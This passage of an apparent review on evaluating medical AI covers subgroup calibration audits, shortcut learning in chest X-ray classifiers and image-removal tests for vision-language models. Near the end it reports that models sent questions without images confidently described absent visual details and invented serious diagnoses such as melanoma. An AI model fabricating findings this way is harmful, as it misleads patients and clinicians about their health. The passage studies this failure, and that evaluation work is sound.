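A tester who checks 40 subgroups at the 5% level should expect two false alarms even if the score is perfectly calibrated. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by 40, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.23 and the required sample to about 240 events, or 12,000 people.

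| True O/E | Events for one subgroup | Events for each of 40 subgroups | People in each of 40, at a 2% event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 864 | 1,822 | 91,100 |
| 1.2 | 236 | 498 | 24,900 |
| 1.3 | 114 | 240 | 12,000 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 101 | 5,050 |

At this event rate, Clalit's minimum subgroup of 5,000 people would have about 100 events, enough to detect a ratio of 1.5 across 40 subgroups but not 1.3. Reporting only the worst subgroup would also be misleading, because with 100 events in each of 40 separate subgroups, the highest ratio would typically be around 1.24 even if the score were perfectly calibrated in all of them.

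An approach that needs less data is to test every subgroup at the 5% level, accept a couple of false alarms, and retest the flagged subgroups on new patients. The first round needs about 114 events per subgroup, and the second covers only a few subgroups. This suits a risk score well because hospitals keep recording new events, although a ten-year outcome takes ten years to observe.

### Choosing and pooling subgroups

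The total number of events limits how many subgroups can be tested. Thirty per cent of Clalit's PCE patients is about 306,000 people. At a 2% event rate, they would have about 6,100 events, enough for 25 separate subgroups of 240 events each if the events were spread evenly. A hospital with 50,000 patients and the same rate could test four. Subgroups of young people need to be larger because fewer of their members have events. At an event rate of 0.5%, a subgroup needs 22,800 people to reach even 114 events.

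The list of subgroups should start with those in which an error would change treatment. An observed-to-expected ratio of 1.3 matters a great deal when many predictions lie just below the treatment threshold, but very little when almost all are far below it. The list should also include groups with a known reason to differ from the people used to develop the score, such as recent immigrants. Grouping by age and sex is natural but may not reveal the errors. For FRAX, *Screening for the primary prevention of fragility fractures among adults* found that observed-to-expected ratios differed widely between studies and that age, sex and baseline risk did not explain the differences well.

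When a subgroup is too small, the tester can merge it with a neighbour, for example by using ten-year age bands instead of five-year ones. This is reasonable if the errors in both groups probably go in the same direction. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for men in the table of groups A and B. Catch-all categories are especially poor choices for merging for this reason. In the children's hospital data in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025), 38.3% of visits had the race category "other", which included people who declined to answer and people whose race was unknown. A doctor could not learn anything about a particular community in this category from a good overall result.

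Another option is to estimate a small subgroup's ratio partly from its own data and partly from everyone else's. If true values of ln(O/E) vary between subgroups with a standard deviation of τ, the subgroup's own estimate gets the weight τ²/(τ² + 1/O). For τ = 0.2 and 25 events, the weight is one half, so if the overall ratio is 1, an observed ratio of 1.5 becomes an estimate of about 1.22. This avoids overreacting to chance, but it also makes a small group with a serious problem look closer to normal.

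Sometimes a subgroup is too small for any method to help. The children's hospital recorded 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, 11 of which ended in admission. An O/E ratio calculated from so few visits could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. The tester should publish that range and say that the score is untested for these patients.

### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

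A score can pass every calibration test and still predict the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm ranked patients by predicted health-care costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs could have found little wrong.

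Multicalibration can make such a problem worse. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but the health system spends 30% less on the second. A model that predicted the same cost for both would treat them equally, but the second group would have O/E = 0.7 in the audit, and the correction would lower its scores. The same could happen with heart disease if one group's heart attacks went unrecorded because its members had worse access to hospitals.

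In Lett and colleagues' other dataset, from an adult emergency department in Boston, about 39% of visits by white patients ended in admission, compared with 14% of visits by Black patients. This label is hard to interpret because age and severity may explain much of the difference, but unequal treatment may explain some of it. A model calibrated to past admissions will reproduce the effects of both.

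Treatment also affects the labels for heart scores. Suppose a group's risk without statins is 10%, half of its members take them, and the drugs cut their risk by a quarter. The observed rate is then 8.75%, so a score that correctly predicts untreated risk has an O/E of 0.875. Lowering the score to match the observed rate would withhold statins from people because the drugs had reduced risk in others like them.

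Calibration tests are still useful despite this objection, since a score that is wrong even about its recorded outcome is hard to defend. But the tester also has to examine the outcome separately. The tester can compare groups at the same score on another measure of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem with costs this way. The tester can also repeat the audit with an outcome that depends less on access to care. Most people with a broken hip go to hospital, whereas many spinal fractures go undiagnosed. If a fracture score appears to overestimate risk in a poor district for spinal fractures but not for hip fractures, missed diagnoses are a likely explanation. Neither check can recover events that no record captures, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explicitly leave unfair data outside the scope of their method.

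### When equal performance misleads

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that the best possible model will usually perform differently in groups with different risks. Many audits treat any subgroup gap in accuracy, sensitivity or AUC as a fault, which the paper argues is unreliable even with plentiful, representative data.

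Suppose everyone has a true risk of either 20% or 5%, the score predicts it exactly, and doctors treat those at 20%. The two groups below differ only in how many people are at high risk.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people at high risk | 50% | 20% |
| O/E at each predicted value | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 54% | 83% |

An auditor who required equal sensitivity would reject a perfect score. To comply, the developer would have to treat low-risk people in B or leave high-risk people in A untreated. The eFalls results may show this effect in practice. The AUC fell to 0.643 among severely frail people, probably because their risks were more alike, as with the intensive-care patients in the Boston sepsis study.

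Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison in which the tester reweights the whole population to resemble the subgroup in some respect, such as its distribution of predicted risks, and compares the weighted performance with the subgroup's own. In the example, weighting the population so that 20% of people are at high risk gives a sensitivity of 50%, the same as in B, so the difference in risk explains the gap. Matching on predicted risk tests whether the groups have the same calibration curve. In experiments with US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained most of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

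A bad model can also pass these comparisons. A score that ignores most of the useful information may be equally poor for similar people in every group, so matching them will show no gap. A score that gives everyone in a subgroup the subgroup's average risk is calibrated on average but does not identify who needs treatment. The tester should therefore check both the score's calibration and how well it ranks people within each subgroup.

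Unrepresentative data cause a more serious problem. Suppose two groups each have a true risk of 5%, but half of the healthy people in the second group never see a doctor and never enter the records. The recorded event rate in that group is 5/(5 + 47.5), or 9.5%. A multicalibrated score will predict 9.5% for the group, which is nearly twice its real risk, and still look perfect in the audit. Pfohl and colleagues show that a well-fitted model still works in the full population if entry into the data depends only on the model's inputs, but not necessarily if entry depends on the outcome together with group membership. The records alone can't distinguish these cases, so the tester has to know how people entered the data or compare the event rates with an outside source, such as a national registry.

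### When the correction is worth making

Methods simpler than multicalibration sometimes suffice. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024), refitting one intercept and one slope for all patients at a large New York health system improved calibration both overall and across subgroups. But in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Platt scaling, which also applies one curve to everyone, improved overall calibration while increasing the differences between groups defined by sex and by residential instability. In Singapore, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* found that recalibrating the PCE helped, but its risk estimates were still inaccurate for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women in one of two cohorts. A developer can therefore try the simple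 adjustment first and use multicalibration if the remaining subgroup errors are larger than chance would produce.

Lett and colleagues tested whether it matters which subgroups the correction covers. They predicted admission from 160,016 visits to the adult emergency department and 22,222 to the children's one. They repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the data. The table gives the average ECE in groups defined by combinations of race, ethnicity and gender.

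| Groups used for the correction | Adult department | Children's department |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Each attribute separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Combinations of attributes | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Correcting combinations of attributes worked best in both departments, and overall AUC changed by no more than 0.01. Correcting single attributes achieved half of the improvement from combinations in the adult department and about four fifths in the children's department.

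Much of the remaining error may be noise. In a bin of 20 patients with a true risk of 30%, the observed rate differs from 30% by about eight percentage points on average, even if the prediction is perfect. Lett and colleagues also let the algorithm correct groups as small as 0.1% of the data to within one percentage point. In the children's training half, the smallest groups would have about 11 visits, which is too few to estimate a rate that precisely. The improvement on test patients suggests that the correction still helped on average, but it is weak evidence that the correction helped the smallest groups.

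A correction also has to work when the patient population changes. In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) used multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration that requires the average prediction to be right in each subgroup but not at every predicted value. They corrected models on one population and tested them on others that differed in place and time or through migration. Across two experiments, the correction reduced the average error in calibration-in-the-large by 71.8% and its variance by 70.7%. These reductions are smaller than those in the 2021 Clalit study, though the models and populations differ too much for a direct comparison.

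Clalit used a multicalibrated model early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when it had few cases of its own. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how researchers started with a model of severe respiratory infection and used the multicalibration algorithm to match its predictions to reported death rates by age and sex. They had also planned to match death rates for people with particular illnesses, but dropped this because they doubted the quality of the published figures.

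The 2025 studies by Lett and Kapash used past records and did not deploy the corrected models. Tseng and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of methods for reducing bias in medical AI, including the Clalit study, and classed none as evidence from clinical implementation. Their search ended in October 2024. The corrected scores can give two patients with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol different risks because of their ethnicity or immigration history. This is hard to justify to a patient when nobody knows why the groups differ. A trial could show whether the corrected scores lead doctors to treat more of the people who would otherwise have a heart attack or fracture.

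## Shortcut probes for chest X-ray classifiers

A feature that misleads an image classifier, such as a chest tube or lettering in the corner of an X-ray, may appear only in the image. Testers then have to suspect the feature before they can test for it, whereas they can stratify by age or ethnicity using patients' records. In three studies of chest X-ray classifiers, the suspicion came from a suspiciously high score, a pattern in a model's mistakes, and the way other researchers had assembled their training data.

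### Pneumonia models that could identify the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its pneumonia labels included cases where the radiologist mentioned the disease only as a possibility.

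A model trained on images from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. In nearly three quarters of the patient pairs used to compute the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, the researchers also tested a rule that ignored the image and gave every patient their hospital's average pneumonia rate. This rule had an AUC of 0.861.

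The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals. Covering them would probably not have hidden the hospital, because most other regions of the image also identified it. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The researchers learned why only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours.

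To test whether a pneumonia model actually uses the hospital to make its predictions, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every dataset had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
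| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, the model did better on the ordinary test and worse on the Indiana data. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, which gives each AUC there a margin of error of about 0.09, so the decline is uncertain, while the rise on the ordinary test is much clearer.

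### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found a shortcut by studying the errors of a model that detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing these errors noticed that many of the cases the model missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

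The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are the ones for whom a warning would be useful, since a collapsed lung can be fatal without treatment.

The gap alone does not prove that the model relied on drains, because patients without a drain may have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence from CheXpert, another large X-ray collection. Earlier research had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, and drains were more common in one sex. The gap between the sexes was significant with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced it (p > 0.1). This supports the view that drains caused much of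 the gap between the sexes, although a non-significant result does not show that the gap disappeared.

### COVID-19 models trained on separate collections

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) had reason to suspect a shortcut before they trained a model. Other researchers had gotten their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and their X-rays of everyone else from another. Any systematic difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly, which DeGrave et al. call worst-case confounding.

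DeGrave and colleagues recreated this arrangement with 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. They built a second dataset, which they expected to be less confounded, from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost roughly half their advantage over chance.

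The drop could have had other causes. For example, authors may choose especially clear cases for their figures, which would make the first dataset easier. The researchers therefore repeated the test, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop remained, and it also remained when they used simpler models.

Researchers looked for shortcuts in COVID-19 classifiers by editing X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other features must have supported that prediction. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted probability. These edits show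 that markers and positioning can influence the models, but a few edited images can't establish how often those features decide a diagnosis.

DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Five probes

A tester who suspects a shortcut can apply these probes, roughly in order of cost:

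1. Predict the site or device from the image. If a separate classifier succeeds, the image contains the information. The tester should also check how well the site alone predicts the label, because a model gains little from recognising a hospital that has the same disease rate as the others.
2. Stratify by the suspected feature. The tester labels the feature in the test images and compares performance with and without it. This shows which patients the model serves badly, but not why.
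3. Break the correlation. In a balanced test set, the feature is equally common among sick and healthy patients, like the coin-toss marker in the opening example. A large fall in performance suggests reliance on the feature, unless the selected cases are also harder for another reason.
4. Mask or insert the feature. If everything else stays the same, a changed prediction shows that the feature affects the model's output on that image.
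5. Test on an outside source. This shows whether performance survives a move, but a fall can have many causes.

A good result on the fifth probe does not rule out a shortcut either. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a model that detects drains could do well at all of them and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model could use these as shortcuts there too.

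An example shows how the second and third probes work together. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, and so do 45 of 900 patients without a collapsed lung. A program that only detects drains has an AUC of 0.875, close to the real model's 0.87. When the sick patients are limited to those without a drain, the program's AUC is 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. The real model's AUC for these patients is 0.77, so it must also use other features. In a test set where half of each group has a drain, the program's AUC falls to 0.5.

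### Why a saliency map is not proof

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which compares the image x with reference images x′. It gives pixel i the score

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where f is the model's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the X-ray with a reference image and measures how much a small change in the pixel would alter the output. It then multiplies this by the pixel's difference from the reference and averages over many blends.

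The maps highlighted markers, image edges and the diaphragm, which gave the researchers specific features to test. But a map only shows where the influential pixels are, so it can't identify which property of them matters. A highlighted lung could mean the model detected disease or responded to the sharpness of the whole picture. The scores also depend on the reference images, and a pixel that matches the reference scores zero even if the model would respond strongly to a change in it. DeGrave and colleagues got similar maps with a second set of references, which partly addresses this concern.

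They also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the lungs, as real disease would, but it often changed markers and image borders too. Together, these changes were usually enough to flip the classifiers' predictions, but the experiment could not show how much each one contributed. The marker swap is better evidence that the marker matters because it isolates that feature.

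### Encoding a feature and relying on it

A model can encode information that it does not use. Suppose its last layer holds two numbers, s for signs of disease and m for the hospital, and its output is 2s + 0m. A second program could read the hospital from that layer perfectly, but changing m would never change the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues' hospital classifier was a separate network, so it did not show that the pneumonia model encoded the hospital, let alone used it.

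Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, developed a test for whether a model relies on an attribute such as age as a shortcut. They vary how strongly the model encodes the attribute and check whether the model's unfairness changes too. They count the attribute's effect as a shortcut if it harms fairness without considerably improving performance.

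In their main experiment, the model looks for effusion, fluid around the lungs. It has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. Training adjusts the shared layers according to

∇L_disease + λ∇L_age,

where each L is the error of one output. A positive λ makes the layers encode age more strongly, and a negative λ removes information about age. The researchers trained 125 models, using 25 values of λ and five random seeds for each. They then froze the shared layers of each model and trained a new linear predictor to estimate age from them. A small error means strong encoding. The error was about 11.9 years for an ordinary effusion model, compared with 6.4 for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the average age.

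The study measured unfairness by how steeply each model's sensitivity and false-positive rate changed with age. It repeated the experiment after removing some patients to widen or close the age gap between people with and without effusion. A negative correlation in the table means that models that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

| Training data | Age gap between sick and healthy | Rank correlation of age error with unfairness |
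|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Widened gap | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | close to zero | 0.12, not significant |

How well a model encoded age would have been a poor guide to its fairness on its own. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed per decade of age by an average of 1.6% after training on balanced data and 47% after training on data with the widened gap.

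In a model of skin conditions, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model detected acne less often in older people. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. That conclusion seems too firm, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The p-value also depends on how many models the researchers train, so with enough models even a trivial correlation would be significant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects a shortcut but does not measure its strength. A developer should therefore also check how much fairer the model becomes when it encodes less about the attribute.

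### Unnatural images, useful features and rare counterexamples

Masking a feature creates an image unlike any in the training data. If a black rectangle over a drain changes the prediction, the model may be responding to the rectangle. A mask that follows the drain's outline still reveals by its shape that a drain was there. The best check is to compare the edit with similar edits elsewhere in the image. DeGrave and colleagues swapped 1,000 random patches the same size as the marker between a positive and a negative image. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Testers can also insert a real marker or drain from another X-ray, which avoids a blank area but can leave visible edges.

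Some suspected features also carry medical information, so removing all trace of them could make a model less accurate. Older people, for example, have a higher risk of many diseases, and hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move. Whether to remove such features depends on the intended use. If a doctor wants to know what an X-ray adds to the patient's history, a model that infers the patient's age and raises its risk estimate accordingly may count age twice. If the model has to sort X-rays without any other information, age may be useful. Brown and colleagues let the developer make this trade-off. On the data with the widened age gap, models that encoded less about age were about half as unfair and only slightly less accurate.

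The hardest problem is a shortage of cases in which the suspected feature and the label disagree. In the example above, only 20 of the 100 patients with collapsed lungs have no drain. If the model detects 75% of those 20, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 290 such patients, which would mean collecting about 1,450 patients with collapsed lungs at random. Searching specifically for untreated cases, for example among X-rays from emergency departments, takes much less effort.

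Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods for correcting shortcuts in image classifiers. They deliberately used little data and a very strong shortcut, which was also present in the validation data that developers use to choose a model. There were so few counterexamples to the shortcut that choosing a model or its training settings became unreliable. With ten counterexamples, for instance, one extra correct answer raises accuracy on them by ten percentage points, so the best-scoring of several models may have come out ahead by chance.

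Most of the methods also needed labels showing which images contained the shortcut, and developers rarely have these. Delzer and Bender tried to generate them with SpRAy, a tool that groups images by their saliency maps, but it performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. The most consistent correction method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited images to the training data. Bender helped introduce that method in 2023, so a comparison by an independent group would be useful.

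### Shortcuts in newer medical models

Newer architectures do not protect a model from badly assembled data. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* tested several modern classifiers on seven categories of retinal photograph, then checked where the photographs came from. All the images of diabetic retinopathy came from a collection with files 1,024 pixels wide, and all the others came from collections with files 512 pixels wide. Width alone separated retinopathy from everything else in 11,221 of 11,223 images. The paper reports results for both the original dataset and a rebuilt one. A developer can run the same check on file size, format and source in minutes, before training. Resizing the images may not remove the clue, because an enlarged small photograph is blurrier than one taken at a higher resolution.

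*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a similar check for less obvious differences. It uses networks that each respond to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This is a reason to prefer the curated datasets, though they could still contain shortcuts that the networks were not built to detect.

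*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that newer models that read both images and text could have good average accuracy but fail on particular diagnoses. Some positive labels in the NIH collection belong to patients whose treatment is complete, so the researchers repeated their main test on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of findings and labels, so that differences in case mix could not explain a gap between groups. These failures may not come from shortcuts, but a developer would have to measure accuracy separately for each diagnosis to notice them.

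*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that other failures depend on properties of the image signal that clinical records do not mention. Grouping images by a model's internal features may not reveal these properties either, since training encourages networks to ignore them. In the pneumothorax study, this grouping worked well for drains, which appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. It did not separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

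*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a way to correct a known shortcut. The researchers used chest X-rays, skin photographs and synthetic brain scans with shortcuts either confined to one spot or spread across the image. The two kinds affected different layers of the networks. The researchers fine-tuned a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the shortcut, then trained a second network on the biased data while making its layers match the teacher's. In many cases, the second network did about as well as one trained on unbiased data. The method needs far fewer shortcut-free images than retraining from scratch, but someone must still know enough about the shortcut to select them.

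It is better to avoid the problem when collecting the data. DeGrave and Janizek recommended in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. A model then gains much less from recognising the hospital, especially if the proportion of positive cases is similar at each one. This would not have prevented the problem with chest drains, because preventing that requires enough X-rays taken before treatment.

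## Medical question answering with the image removed

Many newer medical models take a question along with an image, so they can learn shortcuts from the text as well as from the picture. The simplest way to look for shortcuts in the text is to remove the image and ask the same question. This is a feature-removal check, like masking part of an X-ray, but it removes an entire input.

The check became well known in research on natural language inference, the sentence-pair task from Google's 2020 study. In 2018, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues) and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues) tested classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair. Doing the task properly requires reading both sentences, but the classifiers still scored well above what they would have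 got by always giving the most common answer, as Brown, Yang and colleagues recount in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). This could happen if, for example, the people who wrote the contradictory sentences often used words like "not". Researchers call such a model a partial-input baseline. When it does well, a high score on the full input is weak evidence that a model compared the sentences.

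### Two journal question sets

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how six models that accept images and text answer medical questions when the images are removed. The questions came from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA, and each has a short case description, one or more medical images and a list of possible answers. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.89% to 67.56% on 743 NEJM questions and from 86.59% to 82.91% on 1,141 JAMA questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points on the NEJM set but only one on the JAMA set.

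A model may legitimately score well without the image if the case description is enough for a diagnosis. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks rated JAMA's questions as mostly answerable from text. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the image. The text of these questions may be little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each question has five options, so random guessing would average 20%.

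| Model | With image | Without image | Without image, all wrong options replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 17.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |

GPT-4o scored so low because it often declined to answer, which is the right response to a missing image. The other models did much better than chance until the researchers replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, so the original wrong options must have helped. Question writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, and this resemblance may narrow down the diagnosis. The models may also have seen the questions and their options during training, and this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

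Shuffling the original options lowered the scores of three of the models by between 7 and 11 correct answers out of 175 and did not change o4-mini's, so the evidence that the models relied on the order is weak. In another test, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", which let the models decline to answer. GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose to 42.9%, probably because it had one fewer plausible option to choose from.

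### The mirage score

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, define a measure of how much accuracy survives when the image is gone:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

This ratio is 67.56/80.89, or about 0.84, for GPT-5 on the NEJM questions. On the 175 questions that require the image, it is 0.57. Asadi and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks and found average scores of 0.7 to 0.8, with medical benchmarks at the high end.

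The mirage score does not correct for guessing. A model that guessed at random with and without the image would score 1, even though it had learned nothing from the text. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both of GPT-5's accuracies lowers its score on the image-dependent questions from 0.57 to 0.38. Scores are therefore hard to compare between yes-or-no and five-option questions.

To test how well a model could answer from the text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, without the X-rays, it beat every frontier model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on questions from the same source. The result is strong evidence that the ReXVQA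 questions contain clues to their answers, but it does not measure how well radiologists read X-rays.

The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy without images. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks they tested. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. They suggest that the model works differently when the prompt implies that an image exists. The new prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have contributed. Either way, benchmark designers who ask models to guess will underestimate how many questions a model can answer from text.

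### Three claims that need different tests

People often draw three conclusions from a high score without images, but the removal test directly supports only the one about the benchmark.

| Claim | Test that can support it |
|---|---|
| A model can answer the benchmark's questions from text | Remove the image, or train a text-only model on similar questions |
| The model ignores the images it receives | Keep the question and substitute an image that changes the correct answer |
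| The model will give a confident answer after a failed upload | Drop the image from a request in the deployed software and check whether the response reports the problem |

A model that relies on the text when it has no image may still use the image when it has one. To test whether a model uses the image it is given, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same label for that finding and change if the label is the opposite.

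Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after an opposite-label image swap and 25.7% after a same-label swap. The 22.7-point difference measures how closely its answers follow the finding, and would be zero for a model that ignored the image. With the image removed, Qwen still gave 64.3% of its original correct answers, so a tester who ran only that test might have concluded that the model barely used the image.

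Five of the eight systems were vision-language models, which take both images and text. Three of these used the image by this measure. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed about as many answers after a same-label swap as after an opposite-label swap, so its answers depended on the image but not on the finding. The three that used the image still kept about half of their originally correct answers after an opposite-label swap made those answers wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, the systems scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 82% and 86%.

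Accuracy alone would have hidden some of these differences. On 452 questions, the patient always had the finding, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. A text-only medical model scored 91.8% on these questions, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate vision-language model on the full set.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar substitution on 40 NEJM questions. They replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option, which then became the right answer. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may be harder. But the result is also evidence that GPT-5 uses images, because its two accuracies add up to 135%. A model that ignored the images would give the same answer to both versions of a question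 and could be right about only one, so its accuracies could not add up to more than 100%.

Gradually degrading an image shows when a model's answers become unreliable. If the last step leaves the image completely black, that step is also an image-removal test. In experiments by Hao and Floresca that added noise and then used a black image, MedGemma still answered 37 of 128 radiology questions correctly at the black-image step. The right answer to 34 of those 37 was "no", which was also MedGemma's most common answer to a black image. These correct answers are therefore evidence that MedGemma's default answer happened to be right, not that the model is robust.

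### Failed uploads and wrong images

Asadi and colleagues tested the claim about failed uploads more directly. They sent 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them. GPT-5 also judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt, so its errors would affect these rates.

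The invented findings were often serious. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image, without providing any images. Diagnoses of disease were more common than normal results, and the frequent answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

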